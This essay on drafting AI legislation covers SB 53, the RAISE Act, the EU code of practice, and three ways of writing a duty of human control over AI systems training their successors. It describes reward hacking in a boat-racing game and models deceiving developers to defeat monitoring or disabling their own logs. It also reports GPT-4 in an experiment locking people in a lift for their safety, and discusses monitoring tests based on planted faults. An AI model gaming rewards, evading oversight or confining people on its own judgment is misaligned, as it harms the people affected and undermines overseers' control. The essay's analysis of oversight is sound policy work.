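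New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the "safety and security protocol" with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the developer handles "catastrophic risk" thresholds (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)).

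SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, but doesn't forbid them to create such risks. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so making more promises exposes it to more possible penalties. The act lists the subjects a framework must discuss, but sets no maximum level of risk.

The European Union takes a similar approach to the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) agree to release a model only if its systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms linked to the most advanced models, are "acceptable". Each company decides what is acceptable by defining risk tiers, which must be measurable and based mainly on what the model can do. The company must also add a safety margin and justify its choices. For example, a company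 might decide that a model may explain published laboratory methods but must not be able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus.

Each company therefore turns the standard "acceptable" into its own rule. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that companies have to fix their criteria in advance and so can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. That is better than deciding afterwards, but the code also lets companies update their frameworks. A company could raise its limit in March and release the model in May, as long as it recorded the change, explained it and gave the AI Office the new version.

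On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". This was a political statement and was not legally binding. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also lists four "guardrails" for a proposed agreement among the G20 countries. One is that AI does what people want and "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in".

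The guardrail is more useful to a drafter than the slogan because it divides control into abilities that can be tested separately. For example, an engineer may have a working stop button but no way to detect a fault, or may detect a fault at once but be unable to stop copies of the system running on someone else's computers. The word "we" still needs a definition, since a company, its customers and a government may want different things from the same system.

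| Text | Term | Rule or standard |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million | Rule |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Rule after an incident; part of a standard before one |
| SB 53 | "foreseeable and material risk" | Standard |
| SB 53 | "no meaningful human oversight"; "evading the control" | Standard |
| RAISE Act, original text | "probable consequence" | Standard, but narrower than California's |
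| EU code | "acceptable" risk | Standard, which each company turns into its own measurable tiers |
| EU code | Initial report within two days if a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure | Mostly a rule, though "serious" needs judgment |
| Burnham's call | "always retain control" | "Always" has the form of a rule, but "control" is a standard |

### Why complete instructions are impossible

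*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the instructions people give AI systems with contracts. Engineers often train a system by giving it a reward function, which scores each action it might take. OpenAI once wanted a system to win a boat-racing game but rewarded it for scoring points. The system learned to collect more points by circling a group of targets, so it never finished the race.

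Contracts fail in the same way as reward functions. Suppose a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. The parties could not have listed every possible event, and trying would have cost more than the peas were worth. Some terms would also be useless because a court could not verify whether anyone had broken them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mistakes in a reward function are likewise "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

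Contracts mostly work despite their gaps because the surrounding law and customs fill them. The parties to a contract for peas, for example, don't need to write that the buyer can refuse rotten ones. An AI system doesn't automatically share that background, so the two researchers propose building systems that can learn to fill gaps as people do.

They also describe deliberate gaps. The parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate once they know more, or they may leave a term open so that a judge with better information can complete it after a dispute arises. A legislature that writes "meaningful human control" and leaves the courts to define it is doing much the same.

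### The case for leaving terms open

Lawmakers have unusually good reasons to use open wording when they regulate advanced AI. They know little about how companies will train models in five years, and a number chosen now can quickly become a poor measure. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The people who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet its systemic risk duties. When they published the final text in July 2025, they warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years. The aim was still to regulate the most advanced models, but the threshold was already becoming a poor way to identify them.

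Precise tests are also easier to exploit. The boat in OpenAI's game did exactly what its reward function measured, and a company under commercial pressure can do the same with a statute, as employers in New York City could by changing the weight of a score. Advanced AI makes this worse, because a company could have a capable system search thousands of designs for one that barely passes the legal test. An open duty has no fixed threshold to stay just below, so a judge who found that a model had assisted ten attacks with 40 victims each could hold that the developer had failed to prevent catastrophic harm.

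The extra caution that vague law can encourage may also be worthwhile here. A lender that is too cautious turns away some good customers, while an AI developer that is too cautious might delay a model by three months. That delay is worth accepting if it avoids even a small chance of an irreversible disaster.

Vague wording can also let legislators pass a law they could not otherwise agree on. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) notes that ambiguous drafting helps build consensus because each side can hope its preferred meaning will win. The G20 governments may well agree that people should stay in control of AI years before they could agree on a list of forbidden training methods. They could then add detail to that commitment.

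Both main texts reflect some of this reasoning. SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. The EU AI Office's code calls for interpretation according to its purpose, because AI develops so fast that a literal reading might leave the code ineffective.

These arguments are strong, and no list of precise rules could entirely replace an open duty. But the arguments all depend on someone, whether an AI system, a court or a regulator, interpreting the duty well and early enough for the answer to matter.

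### When an AI system interprets the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should design AI agents to obey human laws. They define an agent as a system that can do computer-based tasks as competently as a human expert, and point out that such systems could do many things that would be illegal if a person did them. Under their proposal, agents would have legal duties but not the rights of a legal person.

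The proposal would give AI agents a set of duties that legislatures have already approved, but it would also require the agents to interpret the law. An agent that processes loan applications would have to decide what "fair" requires thousands of times a day, before a judge had seen any case. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, questions whether developers can durably build legal compliance into a system. Even if they can, two agents that sincerely follow the law might disagree about what it means.

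In one example, he and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift and had to obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. It had heard that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple who seemed unaware of this asked for the lobby, the model decided to lock them in the lift for their own safety. It later interpreted "harm" differently under the same rule and let them out, reasoning that keeping them there might now do more harm than good.

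The researchers then measured how often AI models disagree about such rules. They took 56 principles from a constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and rephrased them as rules. Five other models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The five rules that caused the most disagreement included one to "demonstrate flexibility and clearly prefer human control".

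The measure is strict because it counts a disagreement whenever at least one of the five models departs from the usual answer. If each model independently did so in 13% of conversations, at least one would do so in about half of them. Even so, a developer that used one of these models to enforce a rule about human control could get noticeably different results by switching to another.

He and colleagues found two ways to reduce the disagreement. One was to give all the models the same method of interpretation, such as reading every rule narrowly, which usually helped but worked better for some rules than for others. The other was to rewrite the rules. For this test they used one model and gave it 12 methods of interpretation, adapted from those that lawyers use. They measured disagreement by entropy:

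*D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)*

Here *P(y)* is the share of the 12 interpretations that reach verdict *y*. If there are two possible verdicts and the logarithm is base 2, *D* is 0 when all 12 interpretations agree, about 0.41 when one differs from the other 11, and 1 when they split evenly.

A rule to "minimize overall threats to humanity" had an average disagreement score of 0.413 over 5,000 conversations, roughly what one dissenter in every conversation would produce. The rewritten version, to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", scored 0.033, equivalent to one dissenter in about every twelve conversations. The other four rewritten rules improved similarly.

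Small changes in wording produced these large improvements, but a rule that interpreters agree on isn't necessarily a good one. Another original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and the new version only forbids responses that "promote or condone" them. Interpreters could argue about whether a lemon cake recipe broke the first rule, since it does nothing to oppose slavery, but it plainly doesn't break the second. The rewritten rule may be clearer partly because it requires less. The researchers warn that their method improves consistency without guaranteeing that the new rule means what its author intended.

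A legislature could still use the method cheaply before it votes. It could give a draft duty and 1,000 invented cases to several models and several groups of lawyers, then examine the cases on which they disagree. The results would show where the wording is open to interpretation, but legislators would have to decide how each case should come out.

### Why courts may come too late

The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, but the Court of Justice did not interpret Article 22 until December 2023. It did so in the case of OQ, who had applied for her loan within two months of the GDPR beginning to apply.

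| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The GDPR begins to apply | May 2018 | |
| OQ applies for her loan | July 2018 | 2 |
| The Wiesbaden court refers its questions | October 2021 | 39 |
| The Court of Justice interprets Article 22 | December 2023 | 26 |
| The Wiesbaden court rules for OQ | November 2025 | 23 |

The first interpretation took 67 months and the final result took 90. If a company released a new model every six months, it would have released 11 by the first date and 15 by the second. A court that took as long to interpret "meaningful human control" would be describing how people supervised a model that the company had replaced long before. Credit scoring changed slowly enough for the SCHUFA judgment to remain useful, but methods for training AI may change too quickly for a similar judgment to do so.

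Courts also depend on people bringing cases. CK had lost a phone contract and the Amsterdam drivers had lost their work, so they had a reason to sue. So many people sued SCHUFA that German courts could disagree, try different tests and finally get an answer from the Federal Court of Justice. A single catastrophe doesn't produce such a series of cases. The victims may be dead, the company may be unable to pay, and a judgment about what it should have done will help only if a similar situation arises again.

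Some courts have acted before anyone proved an injury. The Hague court stopped SyRI at the request of campaign groups, and Edward Bridges didn't have to show that facial recognition had misidentified him. A legislature can therefore let organisations challenge a dangerous practice in advance. SB 53 doesn't do this for its main duties, because only California's attorney general can sue for penalties. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is only 0.1% of the damage the act treats as catastrophic.

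Near misses could provide the cases that are lacking. Under SB 53, a developer must report within 15 days if a model deceives it to defeat the developer's monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but nobody needs to have been hurt. If a regulator published a short, anonymous ruling on each report, explaining why the incident did or didn't amount to a loss of control, developers would soon have 20 or 30 examples to learn from.

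California won't get that benefit under the present text. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals and summaries each year. Secrecy is sensible for details that would help an attacker, but a ruling could state that a model had disabled its own activity log without revealing how.

### Tools for making a duty more precise

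Lawmakers can settle some disputes over meaning in advance by defining their terms. The EU code's glossary does this well for the outside attackers that companies should prepare for, describing them as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A security team can build a test around that description. The glossary's definition of "appropriate" is weaker. It defines the word as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, but people can still dispute what "suitable" and "necessary" mean.

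Thresholds are easier to apply than most definitions, but they can go out of date, as the one in the AI Act did. SB 53 therefore requires California's Department of Technology to review some of its terms every year from 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the answer is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are good criteria, and they come very close to testing whether a term has operational meaning. But the review covers only the definitions of frontier models and their developers, not "catastrophic risk", "control" or "meaningful human oversight", which need it more.

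A presumption can help when one side holds the evidence, as it did for the customers who sued SCHUFA. SB 53 uses a similar rule to protect employees who report dangers. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. The act contains no such presumption about control of the models.

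Presumptions work better when the law also requires companies to keep records. A developer that redacts secrets from a document it publishes under SB 53 must keep the redacted information for five years. Under the EU code, companies keep descriptions of their models, tests and safety measures for at least ten years, and give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant test. Random selection prevents a company from choosing its best examples, but if 2% of a model's answers were dangerous, five samples would miss the problem about 90% of the time. The AI Office should use its power to ask for more samples.

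A safe harbour protects a company that follows a specified procedure. Under SB 53, California can approve a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard then meets the state's reporting duty, but breaks the state law if it fails to meet that standard. New York's act also accepts federal rules as alternatives for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

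Incident reporting suits a safe harbour because a regulator can easily compare two deadlines. Human control is not yet suitable because nobody yet knows which procedures secure it, so a developer might follow every step, lose control of its model and still have a full defence. The EU code avoids this by treating a company's adherence to the code as useful, but not conclusive, evidence that it has obeyed the AI Act.

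### Delegating the details to technical standards

The AI Act relies heavily on technical standards instead. It sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as effective human oversight, and leaves European standards bodies to work out the details. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the requirement. Engineers are better placed than judges to specify how quickly a stop function should work, and a committee can revise a standard without waiting for a lawsuit.

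The standards were late, which disrupted the arrangement. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Council gave final approval to the amending regulation in late June 2026, about five weeks before the original start date, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

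The same regulation gave national authorities until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI systems under supervision. Companies could have used these to ask what a vague requirement meant before they risked a fine. The regulation also required the Commission to publish guidance for makers of some high-risk systems, so yet another body became responsible for part of the interpretation.

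The postponement was reasonable because companies would otherwise have had to redesign their systems to meet broad requirements, and perhaps redesign them again when the standards arrived. But applicants rejected by recruitment software have to wait longer for the act's protection because a technical committee missed its deadline. Legislators could reduce this problem by writing a simple temporary rule into the act, such as requiring companies without a recognised standard to test their oversight once a year and give the regulator the results.

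Delegation would be even harder for control of the most advanced models, because a committee can write down good practice only if somebody has discovered it. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, said in November 2026 that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. It can specify tests and records now, but not a method that guarantees control, because nobody has one.

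### Three drafts of one duty

Burnham was particularly worried about AI systems that build better versions of themselves. A legislature that shared this worry might require "meaningful human control over training a successor model". It could write the duty in at least three ways.

The open version repeats the goal: "A developer must keep meaningful human control over the training of any successor model."

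The strict version replaces it with a checklist: "Before a training run of more than 10^25 operations, two employees must sign a written plan. Either of them must be able to stop the run within ten minutes."

The combined version keeps the goal and adds presumptions: "A developer must keep meaningful human control over the training of any successor model, whatever it calls that model. Unless the developer proves otherwise, it has failed to do so if an AI system changed the training data, goals or code without a named employee's approval; if no record shows what that employee examined; or if, in the latest quarterly test, employees missed more than a fifth of the harmful changes that an independent evaluator had planted. The regulator must review these figures every year."

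Suppose an AI system at a large developer proposes 3,000 changes to its successor's training in one week. Five employees each spend 40 hours reviewing them, or four minutes per change. They rely on summaries the same system wrote, and reject 12 changes. Two of the employees signed a plan beforehand, and both can stop the run in two minutes.

Under the open version, lawyers could argue for years about whether this is meaningful control. The developer would point to the 12 rejections and the stop button. Its critics would say that people who depend on the system's own summaries can't supervise it. Without a known limit, the developer can't design its process to barely comply, but it may adopt impressive procedures and hope that a judge accepts them. It also doesn't know what evidence to keep. The first judgment interpreting the wording may become outdated, even though the wording itself won't.

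The developer clearly satisfies the strict version. A regulator could check the signatures and time the stop button in a morning. But the AI system could write the plan as well as the summaries, and the employees could sign the plan without understanding it. A developer might also split one large run into several small ones, unless the law adds their operations together, as SB 53 does for later changes to a model. The threshold will also become outdated. If engineers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs 8 × 10^25 operations today would need only 10^25 in three years, and the developer could train an equally capable successor without any signatures.

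Under the combined version, the result depends on how well the employees review. If the evaluator plants 40 harmful changes among the 3,000 and the employees find ten, they have missed three-quarters and the presumption applies. If they find 36, the presumption doesn't apply, and four minutes per change may be enough. A regulator can obtain this evidence before the successor exists, without waiting for someone to be injured.

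This version also has weaknesses. Employees may concentrate harder if they know when the test is coming, so the evaluator should choose the week without warning them. An evaluator who wants to be hired again might plant obvious faults. The EU code's definition of an independent evaluator would help, since it excludes anyone who depends financially on the company. A small test is also imprecise, as with the files planted among fraud reviewers' cases. A team that finds 80% of harmful changes on average would fail a test containing 40 of them about two times in five.

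| | Open version | Strict version | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | No fixed line to exploit, but impressive procedures may persuade a judge | Sign without reading; split the run into smaller ones | Prepare for the test; choose a lenient evaluator |
| Proof | Unclear which records matter | Signatures and a timed stop | Approvals, review records and test results |
| Obsolescence | The words last, but early judgments may not | The threshold ages quickly | Planted faults and pass marks need regular revision |

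The hardest problem for the combined version is that people design the planted faults. A more capable AI system might make a harmful change that no evaluator would have thought of, and reviewers who found 36 out of 40 planted faults could miss it. The test is a useful measure of whether reviewers are paying attention and understand ordinary faults, but a good result doesn't prove that they control the system.

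The combined version is still the best of the three, because the developer knows what to record, the regulator can check it in time, and a court can use the general duty against a trick that the presumptions don't cover. But if AI systems become so capable that no team can find four-fifths of the planted changes, and no developer can prove control in another way, the duty will in practice forbid companies to let AI systems train their successors. Some legislators would welcome that and others would want to lower the pass mark, so they should debate it before they vote on the text.
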